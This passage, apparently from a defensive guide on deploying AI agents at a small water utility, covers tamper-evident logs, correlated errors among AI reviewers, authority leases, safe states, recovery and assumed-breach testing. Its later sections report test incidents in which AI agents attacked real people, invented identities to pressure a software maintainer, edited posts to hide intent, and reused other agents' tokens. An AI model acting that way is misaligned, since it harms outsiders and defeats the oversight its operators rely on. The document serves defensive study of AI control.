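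An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash so that the chain has no mismatches. Deleting the third entry also leaves a shorter but consistent chain. The utility therefore needs to keep the latest hash, 2fd8, where the intruder cannot reach it. For example, a printer in the control room could print the latest hash every hour. If recalculating the log's hashes no longer produces the printed one, somebody has changed or removed an entry.

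A matching hash proves that nobody has altered these entries since the printout, but not that the first entry was true when the system wrote it. The sensor was wrong at 09:00, and the log has preserved its false reading. The chain also cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded.

Whoever controls the software that writes the log can enter false records from the start. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends denying agents write access to logs and using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. At the utility, the policy gate could write the log, and staff could record their hand tests in a paper book. An investigator who compared the two would find the false reading.

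### AI models as reviewers

A second AI model could check many of the requests that people have no time to read. If a model took five seconds per request, two copies could handle the 1,200 requests an hour that would occupy 40 people. A model also doesn't develop approval fatigue. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using a second agent to check new tasks against policy before they run.

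A second reviewer helps less the more its mistakes overlap with the first's. Suppose an intruder causes 1,000 harmful requests and each reviewer misses 10 per cent of them. The first misses 100. If the second's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those, so 1 per cent of the harmful requests get past both. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, all 100 get past both.

Between these extremes, when both reviewers have the same miss rate:

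*share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)*

Here *p* is the miss rate of each reviewer and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always fail together. With a miss rate of 10 per cent:

| Correlation between errors | Harmful requests that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.21 | 29 |
| 0.56 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 |

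The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), a study in which AI models judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For a panel of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two styles of prompt each, the average correlation was 0.21. The researchers estimated that the ten judges supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The study did not test reviews of security requests, so the correlation for the utility's reviewers could be higher or lower.

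Other studies found shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of AI judge.

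Buying the second model from another company is therefore not enough. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller ones, but the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A vote among six leading and five smaller models was right in 91.5 per cent of cases, compared with 93.3 per cent for a vote among the three leading models from different companies.

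All of these studies measured mistakes that models made when they had accurate information. In a compromised network, both models may read the same falsified data, and even two flawless reviewers would then agree on the wrong answer. Suppose 5 per cent of harmful requests rest on false data that both reviewers trust, and their other errors are independent, so that both miss 1 per cent of the rest. Together they would miss about 6 per cent of harmful requests. An intruder who can falsify the data has good reason to do so for every harmful request, and the reviewers might then miss nearly all of them.

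Giving the second reviewer different evidence is more useful than adding a third that reads the same logs. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that checks on an agent's success should rely on evidence from outside the model's own account. The utility's second model could read the hand-test results and the network switches' traffic records without seeing the first agent's explanation. For high-impact actions, it should be able to refuse a request or refer it to a person, but not give the final approval. An intruder who deceived the second model could then delay an action but could not get an overdose approved.

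### Affordable out-of-band channels

Hand tests and separate approval devices both need an out-of-band channel, a communication path that does not depend on the network being supervised. A large company can build a second network with its own accounts and administrators. A small utility probably cannot afford one, but telephones, local gauges and site visits can serve many of the same purposes.

A telephone call works if the telephone is separate from the computer network. Many office telephones share that network, so staff should use mobile phones or handheld radios that the fleet-management system does not control. The approver should ring a number from a paper list and ask the operator at the plant to read out the action, the target and the current gauge reading. If somebody rings the approver instead, the approver should hang up and ring the listed number, because software can imitate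 a voice. Salt Typhoon's intrusions show that telephone companies can be compromised too, but an intruder would still have to compromise a second system and interfere at the right moment.

Local gauges are useful when they show a measurement without sending it through a controller. A pressure gauge on a pipe or a marked tube on the side of a tank is cheap, and an intruder cannot change it remotely, but it needs regular calibration. Langner says that Stuxnet reached Natanz on contractors' equipment, so the contractor who services the networked sensors should not be the only person who checks the gauges.

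The main burden is likely to be staff time. Suppose six actions a day need outside confirmation, and each requires a ten-minute hand test by one person and a five-minute call between two people. That is 20 minutes of work per action, or two hours a day, which a small utility could manage as long as it reserved these checks for actions that could do serious harm.

Slow channels also have to fit the time available. A 40-minute drive to a remote pumping station is acceptable when staff have four hours to correct a chlorine dose, but too slow when they have half an hour to decide whether to disconnect plant control. For that decision, the approver needs to reach somebody already at the plant. Staff should test the channel on every shift, because an intruder who blocks it may delay both approvals and orders to stop an agent.

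## Stopping agents and recovering after an intruder is found

A stop order works only if it reaches everything that is still acting. Suppose an engineer at the utility presses "stop" on the defence agent's control page, and the order travels over the office network to the agent's machine. An intruder who controls a router on the way can discard the order and send back a reply that the agent has stopped. The order may also reach the agent but not its sub-agents or the commands already queued in the fleet-management system. In each case, the control page shows the agent as stopped while machines keep going offline.

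### Authority leases

An authority lease avoids this problem by making the agent's permission temporary. The policy gate carries out the agent's requests only while a lease is in force, and a five-minute lease expires unless the gate receives a signed renewal. The engineer stops the agent by withholding the next renewal, so an intruder can't keep it running by blocking messages.

Suppose the agent makes one change a minute. If an intruder blocks the stop order and the engineer needs 30 minutes to reach the gate and switch it off by hand, the agent makes 30 more changes. A five-minute lease would limit it to five changes.

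Both figures are measured from the moment somebody decides to stop the agent, so a lease does not shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. If a program renews the lease regardless of what happens, a misled agent can keep working for weeks. A separate machine should therefore renew the lease only while certain conditions hold, such as the agent staying within its caps and the latest hand test agreeing with the sensor. Any one person on duty should be able to stop the renewals.

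The gate should time the lease with its own timer. If it takes the time from a network server, an intruder can set that server's clock back and extend the lease. Like a signed approval, each renewal also needs a number that the gate accepts only once. Neither measure helps if the intruder controls the gate or the machine that issues the renewals.

The main drawback of a lease is that an intruder can halt the agent by blocking renewals for five minutes, and an intruder may well want to halt the defence agent. Ordinary faults can also halt an agent. With one renewal attempt per lease, the gate must receive 288 renewals a day. If one in 1,000 is lost by chance, the agent halts about every three and a half days. Sending a renewal every minute nearly eliminates these accidental halts, because five in a row would have to be lost, but an intruder can still block them all.

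The utility can reduce this drawback by giving permissions leases of different lengths. Permission to erase servers could expire after five minutes, and permission to isolate office laptops after four hours, since the cap of ten already limits the harm. An intruder would then have to block renewals for up to four hours to stop the isolations, and an alarm at the first missing renewal would give staff most of that time to respond.

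### A safe state for each agent

When a lease expires, the gate blocks new requests but doesn't undo the agent's last actions, so the dosing pump keeps running at the last rate it received. The managers therefore have to choose a safe state for each agent, which is the condition the equipment moves to when the agent loses its authority.

| System | If it simply stops | A safer state |
|---|---|---|
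| Defence agent | The intruder can move without resistance. | Existing isolations stay, the logs keep recording, and an alarm calls the engineer. |
| Chlorine dosing pump | Customers may receive water with live microbes. | A simple controller holds the last dose a person approved, and staff test the water every hour. |
| Main water pumps | Pressure falls, and dirty water can seep into leaking pipes. | Switches at the tank start and stop the pumps according to the water level. |

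Only a person should release an isolated machine, because if isolation ended when the lease expired, an intruder could free the machine by blocking a renewal. The dosing pump should return to the last dose a person approved, because the current dose may be based on falsified sensor readings.

Different parts of one system may need different safe states. On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, lost reliable radio and radar links. It held aircraft that had not taken off but let those already in the air continue and land, according to Hindustan Times' *Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy explains what caused FAA nationwide ground stop*.

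### Manual operation in Ukraine

The safest state may be one in which people run the equipment by hand. An attack on Ukraine's electricity distributors on 23 December 2015 shows how much manual operation can achieve. A joint report by the SANS Institute, a security training company, and the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre reconstructed the attack in March 2016. Intruders had stolen staff passwords months before the attack. On the afternoon of 23 December, they logged in to the control systems of three regional companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers.

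The intruders also attacked the means of recovery. They overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. They wiped computers, interfered with backup power at control centres and flooded a call centre with fake calls. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within one to six hours.

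The control systems took much longer to repair. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in March 2016 that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months after the attack, and that workers had to operate breakers by hand. She added that many American power systems have no manual backup, so crews there might take longer to restore power.

The utility can estimate its own manual response. Suppose it has 24 pumping stations and four crews, and a crew needs 40 minutes to drive to a station and set it by hand. Each crew has six stations, so the last ones come under manual control after four hours. If the storage tanks hold only three hours' supply, the utility needs six crews, which would finish in two hours and 40 minutes. Staffing even six stations around the clock for two months would take about 30 employees. (All these figures are illustrative.)

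### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Staff often have to choose a safe state before they know whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary fault. Three large failures within five days in November 2026 raised the question of which it was, and the organisations involved attributed all three to faults.

*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the FAA's trouble began at about 3:30 pm Eastern time on 13 November and spread to 17 of its 22 en-route control centres. The agency stopped departures 24 minutes later. Its ageing equipment was receiving roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which an attacker trying to overload the network could also cause. The FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, stabilised the network by blocking two remote sites, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.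 As a precaution, the FAA also switched off the function responsible for the flood on about 60 similar routers. Departures resumed at 8:15 pm. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop.

Officials could not immediately rule out an attack. The homeland security secretary said that night that "there's nothing certain right now", and the FBI was still assisting two days later, according to *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have hit the FAA* (Ma, 2026). The transportation secretary said that security agencies had seen none of the usual "footprints" of an attack. That alone would be weak evidence against involvement by a group like Volt Typhoon, which leaves few traces, but investigators also found a technical explanation.

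On 1 December, the FAA's administrator told Congress that a technician had struggled to install a router in Arkansas because of a fault in the fibre-optic line. The technician forced the installation through, which flooded a backup copper line with signals, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. This finding was preliminary. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router's maker said its device had worked as the installer configured it. None of the three described an intruder.

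Microsoft's failure had begun a day earlier, in the gateway servers that connect users to email and related services. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a hidden software defect that made the servers freeze under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams messaging traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft's systems then redirected traffic from the frozen servers to working ones, which overloaded those too. More than 80 per cent of the servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. The outage lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as the cause.

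JPMorgan Chase's customers had trouble with payments and online accounts on 16 November. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that the bank blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and said the problem was not cyber-related. An FBI official traced it to a software release that day, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, and transactions were posting normally by evening. The bank published much less technical detail than Microsoft did, so outsiders have little evidence for checking its account.

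Waiting for a confirmed cause would not have helped in these emergencies. Microsoft's final report came eight days after its outage began, and the FAA's preliminary analysis took nearly three weeks. The ground stop was sensible because unreliable radar is dangerous whatever the cause. A utility can sort its first responses by whether they would help regardless of the cause.

| Response | If the cause is a fault | If the cause is an attack |
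|---|---|---|
| Move the agents to their safe states | Some work slows down. | The intruder can do less through the agents. |
| Block the source of abnormal traffic | The flood may end. | The intruder may lose a connection. |
| Restart failed servers | Service may return. | Staff lose evidence, and the intruder may return. |
| Move work to spare servers | This helps if the spares have enough capacity. | The intruder may reach the spares. |
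| Restore yesterday's backup | This may undo a bad update. | This may bring back the intruder's changes. |

Staff can usually move agents to safe states and block abnormal traffic immediately. They should copy the evidence before they restart or restore anything, unless the delay would endanger people.

### Evicting an intruder now or mapping first

Once investigators confirm that there is an intruder, they must choose between closing the one account they have found and watching it to map the rest of the intruder's access. Closing the account reveals the investigation, and the intruder may switch to another account, destroy evidence or do damage while it is still possible. Continuing to watch gives the intruder time, which they may use to steal more or reach the plant. Guidance that CISA and its Five Eyes partners issued in September 2020 lists premature password resets among common mistakes,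 because an intruder who holds several sets of credentials will use another.

A rough calculation can help the utility decide whether to evict the intruder now or map its footholds first. Suppose an eviction today has a 60 per cent chance of missing a foothold, a week of mapping would reduce that to 20 per cent, and a failed eviction costs $1 million. Mapping would then save $400,000 on average. If the intruder has a 2 per cent chance each day of doing $5 million of damage, the week's delay would cost about $660,000 on average, so the utility should evict now. At 0.5 per cent a day, the delay would cost about $170,000, so mapping first is better. These figures are illustrative, and nobody can estimate an intruder's intentions so precisely.

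If the intruder can reach chemical dosing, the utility should disconnect the plant at once, even if this alerts the intruder. Investigators can keep watching the office network. The utility can also let both agents' leases expire immediately. This may look like a lost connection to the intruder, so it gives less warning than cancelling a batch of accounts.

### The order of recovery

The order of recovery matters because a step taken too early may destroy evidence or give the intruder new passwords. At the utility, staff would proceed as follows:

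1. They preserve evidence. Before anyone switches off an affected machine, they copy its working memory, the text the agent read, the agent's stored notes and the policy gate's log. They also check the log against its last printed hash. If the agent is still doing harm, they first tell the gate to refuse its requests, which leaves the evidence intact.
2. They restrict the agent to reading, and confirm that its sub-agents, scheduled jobs and waiting commands have stopped too.
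3. They cancel the credentials of the agent, its tools and its administrators, and issue new ones only to clean machines. An intruder who still controls an old machine could steal the new password as well. A Windows domain also accepts the previous password of the account that signs its login tickets, so staff have to change that password twice.
4. They clear the agent's memory and look for altered settings. Investigators may not know when the intrusion began, so an older copy of the memory could contain planted notes too. It is safer to start with an empty memory and re-enter the few facts the agent needs. Staff compare alarm limits, gate rules and tool descriptions with copies they kept offline.
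5. They rebuild machines from software and backups that the intruder could not have changed. If each computer takes two hours of work, ten people working eight hours a day need 50 days to rebuild all 2,000. The domain controller, the policy gate and the plant's workstations should therefore come first.
6. They restore the agent's authority in stages. The defence agent might first only read logs, then propose isolations for a person to approve, then isolate up to two machines on its own, and finally return to its cap of ten. It should pass a test before each stage, however quiet the network has been.

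Recovery can cause further failures. When Microsoft's servers came back, waiting traffic overwhelmed them and they froze again, so engineers had to restore traffic gradually. The engineers also had to take each server through five steps, including two restarts, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Workday, which supplies payroll and personnel software, had an outage on 13 November while testing its disaster recovery site. Services there unexpectedly connected to the live databases, and the company shut customers out to protect their data, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. The utility should therefore keep rebuilt machines on a separate network until staff have checked them.

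Responders also need one shared account of what they know. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, Microsoft's engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats, and an executive described a "fog of war" in which they struggled to keep track of theories and decisions. At the utility, one person could keep that record on paper or on a computer never connected to the affected network.

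### Tracing and correcting past decisions

Rebuilding the machines does not correct what the agents did while they relied on false data. Investigators start with the falsified source and trace which of the agents' actions relied on it.

Suppose staff check a remote flow meter by hand every Monday, and it was right one Monday and wrong the next. The false readings could have started at any time in between, so investigators treat the whole week's readings as suspect. The agents took 1,000 actions that week. The gate's log shows that 120 of them used the meter's readings, and that another 30 relied on results of those actions, such as a note in memory or a warning to the other agent. Investigators estimate the true flow from tank levels and the pumps' electricity use, then work out the 150 decisions again. If 90 come out the same, staff have 60 left to correct. Without a record of inputs, they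 would have to examine all 1,000. (These figures are illustrative.)

The log must include all the text the model received before each action, even if the model cited only one reading as its reason. Any part of that text may have influenced the decision, and a model's explanation of its own output can be wrong.

Staff can then reverse some of the 60 actions, such as the isolation of a healthy laptop. They should usually start with the latest, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. Before each reversal, they also need to check it against what they now know, since an account that the agent revoked for a bad reason may still belong to the intruder.

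Other actions need compensation, a new action that offsets the effect of the old one. Database engineers have used this idea since Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described it in 1987 for long transactions that a system cannot simply cancel. If the operations agent has put too much chlorine in the storage tank, staff can dilute the water or neutralise the chlorine before the water reaches customers. If the agent has paid a false invoice, the utility can ask for the money back but may not get it.

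Extra time can sometimes prevent a permanent loss. During Microsoft's outage, its email service kept retrying delayed messages for 48 hours instead of 24, and the company found no permanently lost business messages.

Nobody can take back data that an intruder has copied or water that customers have drunk. If water with too much treatment chemical in it has left the tank, the utility has to warn customers, supply safe water and tell doctors the likely dose and when people drank the water.

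## Testing the whole arrangement before and during use

The utility's safeguards rely on one another. The cap on isolations limits the damage only if the policy gate counts them correctly, and the hourly water test protects customers only if somebody on the night shift performs it. The managers cannot tell from the plan whether everything will work at once, so they need to test the agents, the limits and the staff together before either agent gets real authority.

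### The assumed-breach exercise

In an assumed-breach exercise, the utility gives testers control of something that the agents or their supervisors depend on, and the testers try to do as much harm as they can with it. In an ordinary security test, the testers must first break into the network. If they fail, the managers learn only that these testers could not get in within the time they had.

1. The managers write down the most harm they would accept.
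2. The testers take control of one dependency. It might be a data source such as the chlorine sensor, an agent's credential, the display a supervisor reads, or the channel that carries stop orders.
3. The testers attack at a time the staff do not know, and the staff respond with their normal tools and numbers. A referee records what happens and can end the exercise.
4. After testing each dependency alone, the testers take control of two at once.

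Dependencies should be tested in pairs because most safeguards compare one source with another. A falsified sensor does little harm while the hand test is reliable, so the arrangement may easily pass a test that compromises only the sensor. Ten dependencies make 45 pairs, which is too many for a small utility to test. It should start with pairs in which control of one dependency would hide or prolong an attack through the other, such as a sensor and the screen that displays its alarms.

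Any arrangement will fail if the testers control enough of it. The managers need to know how many dependencies the testers must control to make it fail, and whether an intruder could take control of all of them with one stolen password.

### Harm as the pass criterion

The arrangement passes if harm stays within the stated bound, however the agent behaves. Raftari uses the same criterion for tests of AI agents: "A successful test is not one in which the model behaves politely". The utility fails the test if the water becomes unsafe, even if the agent calculated the right dose from a falsified sensor reading. If the agent follows a planted instruction to isolate every machine, the utility still passes as long as the gate stops it at ten.

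The bound must also cover inaction. A defence agent that never acts would pass a test that only counts healthy machines wrongly isolated, so some tests should include a real attack and limit how many machines the testers may reach.

The referee should measure:

- the time to notice
- correct and incorrect interventions
- the number of changes the agent made before it stopped
- reviewer workload, including how many ordinary requests had to wait
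- the time to restore normal service and correct the wrong actions

The referee must count both kinds of intervention, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every harmful request. Raftari suggests hiding prohibited requests among genuine ones. Suppose the testers hide 20 among 200, and the reviewers refuse 17 of them along with 9 harmless requests. They have caught 85 per cent of the harmful requests, but about a third of their 26 refusals were wrong. (These figures are illustrative.)

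### A worked example with one failure

Suppose the utility sets two bounds. The chlorine dose must stay below 4 milligrams per litre, and the defence agent's mistakes must cost no more than $2,000, which is ten wrong isolations at $200 each. The utility runs six tests on a replica of its network. The results are illustrative.

| Testers control | Time to notice | Harm before the stop | Time to restore | Result |
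|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine sensor | 64 minutes | The dose rises from 1.0 to 1.2 milligrams per litre, where the gate holds it. | 2 hours | Pass |
| Defence agent's credential | 10 minutes | Ten healthy machines isolated | 1 hour | Pass |
| Shift manager's screen | 3 minutes | None, because the separate approval device shows the true request | None needed | Pass |
| Stop channel | 20 minutes | One healthy machine isolated | 50 minutes | Pass |
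| Alarms | 10 minutes | Ten healthy machines isolated | 1 hour | Pass |
| Alarms and stop channel | 10 minutes | 30 healthy machines isolated | 2 hours 15 minutes | Fail |

In the fifth test, the testers staged alarms on 90 machines. The agent isolated ten, which was its cap, and alerted the engineer. The engineer saw that the machines were healthy, stopped the agent and released them from isolation.

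The engineer did the same in the sixth test, but the testers discarded the stop order and made the control page show that the agent had stopped. Releasing the ten machines freed ten places under the cap, so the agent took ten more offline from the 80 alarms still waiting. The engineer assumed these were old commands still in the queue and released those machines too, and the agent took another ten offline. The engineer walked to the gate and switched it off 105 minutes after the first alarm. The test cost $6,000, three times the bound. Two of the engineer's four interventions had made things worse, and 14 ordinary requests had waited for the only reviewer on duty.

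Each part had worked as its designers intended, but the cap limited how many machines were isolated at one time, while the bound applied to the total number isolated. The utility therefore changes the gate so that releasing a machine no longer lowers the count, and only a person at the gate can reset it. When the testers repeat the attack, the agent stops after isolating ten machines.

If the managers had blocked only the trick that the testers used to discard the stop order, an intruder might have found another. Under Raftari's rule for restarting after an incident, which applies here, the correction should remove the cause of the harm, not just the last method used to produce it. But the managers' new rule could leave the agent with no places for a real attack after a morning of false alarms, so the utility has to include real attacks when it repeats its tests.

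### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a security challenge on simulated networks. The test shows how difficult failure counts are to interpret. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

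In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

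Four conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. Nobody had told the agents not to attack outside systems or deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs with a correct prompt. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and the missing filters.

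The public cannot use the models in this configuration, so the result does not give a failure rate for ordinary products. It also does not show how well a company's defences would work, because the test included neither an intruder nor a supervised workplace. AISI could not establish when the agents believed their targets were real, so the result does not show how often an agent would knowingly attack a real person.

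AISI later examined that last question by giving Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). It sometimes agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out. A utility therefore cannot rely on a written warning to an agent to limit harm.

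### The statistics of rare failures

Ten failures in 122 runs is a rate of 8.2 per cent. Wilson's method, which suits small counts, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. If the runs were independent and equally likely to fail, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate about 95 per cent of the time.

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. CyberScoop reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens another agent had left behind. The uncertainty interval should therefore be wider. If the 122 runs held only as much information as 61 independent ones, it would run from about 3.6 to 17.8 per cent.

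The rate of unsanctioned actions also varied by model. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent), and the other five models in none of their 44. The overall rate of 8.2 per cent (10 of 122 runs) therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model.

A test with no failures leaves uncertainty too. If each run has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time is roughly:

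*highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ number of clean runs*

If an agent completes 122 test runs without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 2.5 per cent. An agent that failed at that rate and did 40 tasks a day would fail about once a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean runs.

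The 14.4 and 2.5 per cent figures are averages over the conditions tested. Neither is an upper limit on the risk from an intruder, who can look for the worst condition and create it repeatedly. Suppose an agent always fails in one situation out of every 1,000 and never in the others. A test of 122 random situations has an 89 per cent chance of missing that one, and the testers would then report a failure rate below 2.5 per cent. An intruder who discovered the situation could make the agent fail every time.

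Anthropic's study of the AISI incident shows how much the starting point matters. Anthropic restarted the models from a particular point in the record of the attack. Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83 per cent of the replays (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Anthropic chose that point because it wanted to study the attack, and an intruder would have similar reasons to steer an agent towards a similar point.

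Failure rates, such as how often the night shift misses a water test, help the managers plan for ordinary faults. For attacks, the managers should assume that the agent fails every time and calculate the resulting harm. With the corrected cap, wrong isolations would cost $2,000 before somebody resets the count.

### Protecting outsiders during a test

Testing an agent that has real tools can harm people who never agreed to take part, as the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI showed. The utility should run its exercises on separate machines with no route to the internet, and check before and during each run that they remain cut off. The chlorine tests should use a spare controller connected to a simulated tank, never to water that customers will drink.

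The utility also needs to check the names it uses in tests. In one of Anthropic's incidents and one of Google's, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. The utility can use domain names that standards bodies reserve for testing, and invented credentials that don't work outside the replica.

Tests need to be monitored while they run. AISI's agents were active from 25 July, but its security team noticed them only on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged traffic leaving through Tor. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring built for the evaluation, which AISI did not have, might have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and use short-lived credentials. It also warns against relying only on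 prompts or the model's own safeguards.

In a compromised network, an intruder may watch the exercise and learn the agent's cap and how staff respond. This is another reason to use a replica and to keep the results on paper or on a computer that never joins the main network. A real attack may begin during the exercise, and staff may dismiss it as part of the test. The referee should therefore keep a paper list of the testers' actions, and staff should be able to ask by radio whether an event is on it.

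### When to repeat the tests

A passing result applies only to the arrangement the utility tested. Zhu and Cai argue that evaluators should assess a single system made up of the model, the software around it, its environment and the person or institution that delegates authority. A different interface can noticeably change what an agent does even if the model stays the same, so a small software update can make an old result unreliable.

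| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of the present one | Every test |
| New tool or permission | Tests in which the testers control that tool or misuse that permission, alone and in pairs |
| Network change | Tests of the stop channel, the network segments and the outbound connections |
| New staffing or shift pattern | Tests that depend on response time, especially at night |
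| Incident or near miss | The failed case, and other attacks with the same cause |

If a supplier can update the model without notice, the utility should insist on a fixed version. The agent should go back to reading logs and proposing actions until it has passed the repeated tests.

The utility also has to repeat tests when attackers improve, even if its own network hasn't changed. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

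The models faced easier conditions than a real intruder usually would. Nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error let the models reach protected services from their starting point. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But a utility that had tested its defences only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have had no warning of what the newer models could do.

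### Evidence for wider authority

The Australian Signals Directorate advises expanding an agent's autonomy as confidence grows and recommends regular attacks by testers. Zhu and Cai set no numerical threshold, but they would first want evidence that the agent's authority has limits, that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely, and that human control suits the task.

The utility can turn this advice into a rule by testing the agent at each new level of permission before granting it. Suppose the managers want to raise the defence agent's cap from 10 machines to 20. The worst-case cost doubles to $4,000, and somebody has to accept that figure in writing. The testers then stage alarms to test the higher cap at night, with the usual single engineer on duty, and repeat the combined attack on the alarms and the stop channel. Staff also show that they can restore 20 machines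 in an acceptable time. The managers should widen one permission at a time, because otherwise they may not know which change caused a failure.

The agent must also perform well in ordinary work, although this cannot replace these tests. An agent that often isolates healthy machines is disruptive even without an intruder.

### Raftari's proposals for assurance

In a paper comparing the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents, Raftari proposes a continuous cycle of testing. An organisation would identify possible failures, turn the agent's limits into rules that software enforces, check those limits before each run, monitor the run as it happens, and require evidence before restarting after an incident. Raftari says that nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole.

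Organisations have already adopted several of the separate measures.

| Proposal | What organisations have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce network limits from outside the agent's machines | OpenAI cut connections after the Hugging Face incident, then removed internet access from its most advanced training. | An agent in training still reached an outside chatbot in September, before the full ban. |
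| Use separate agents to search for ways out | OpenAI set agents to attack its own training environments. | They found flaws in almost every service that still had a connection. |
| Monitor each run and block forbidden actions | Anthropic and AISI added such monitoring. | Neither has shown how many violations it prevents. |
| Restart only after making corrections | AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had changed its network controls, monitoring and test design. | It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. |

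Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports the OpenAI results, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes AISI's restart. OpenAI's search for flaws is the strongest support for Raftari's approach, because it found weaknesses that remained after the company had tightened its controls. The other changes followed accidents, and several happened together, so their separate effects are unknown.

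Raftari describes experiments that could distinguish between them. One would compare enforced limits with written instructions, and another would test whether agents probe their boundaries less when they have a permitted way to give up. He also says what would count against his framework, such as finding that ordinary controls perform equally well at lower cost.

Raftari's mathematics is less useful at present. He suggests scoring six kinds of protection from 0 to 1 and taking either the lowest score or the product of all six. If every score is 0.9, the first method gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.53. The product is appropriate when every protection has to work. If the protections are instead independent backups, any one of which could prevent the harm, the chance that all six fail would be one in a million. An organisation therefore has to know how its protections depend on one another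 before combining the scores, and Raftari acknowledges that shared weaknesses need to be measured separately.

The framework also needs a change before a utility can use it in a compromised network. Raftari wants software to stop an agent automatically when warning signs, such as repeated failures or unexpected outside contact, pass a set threshold. That works well when the agent is the danger, but an intruder at the utility could fake those signs to switch off the defence agent. Testers should therefore try both to trigger the automatic stop and to prevent it.
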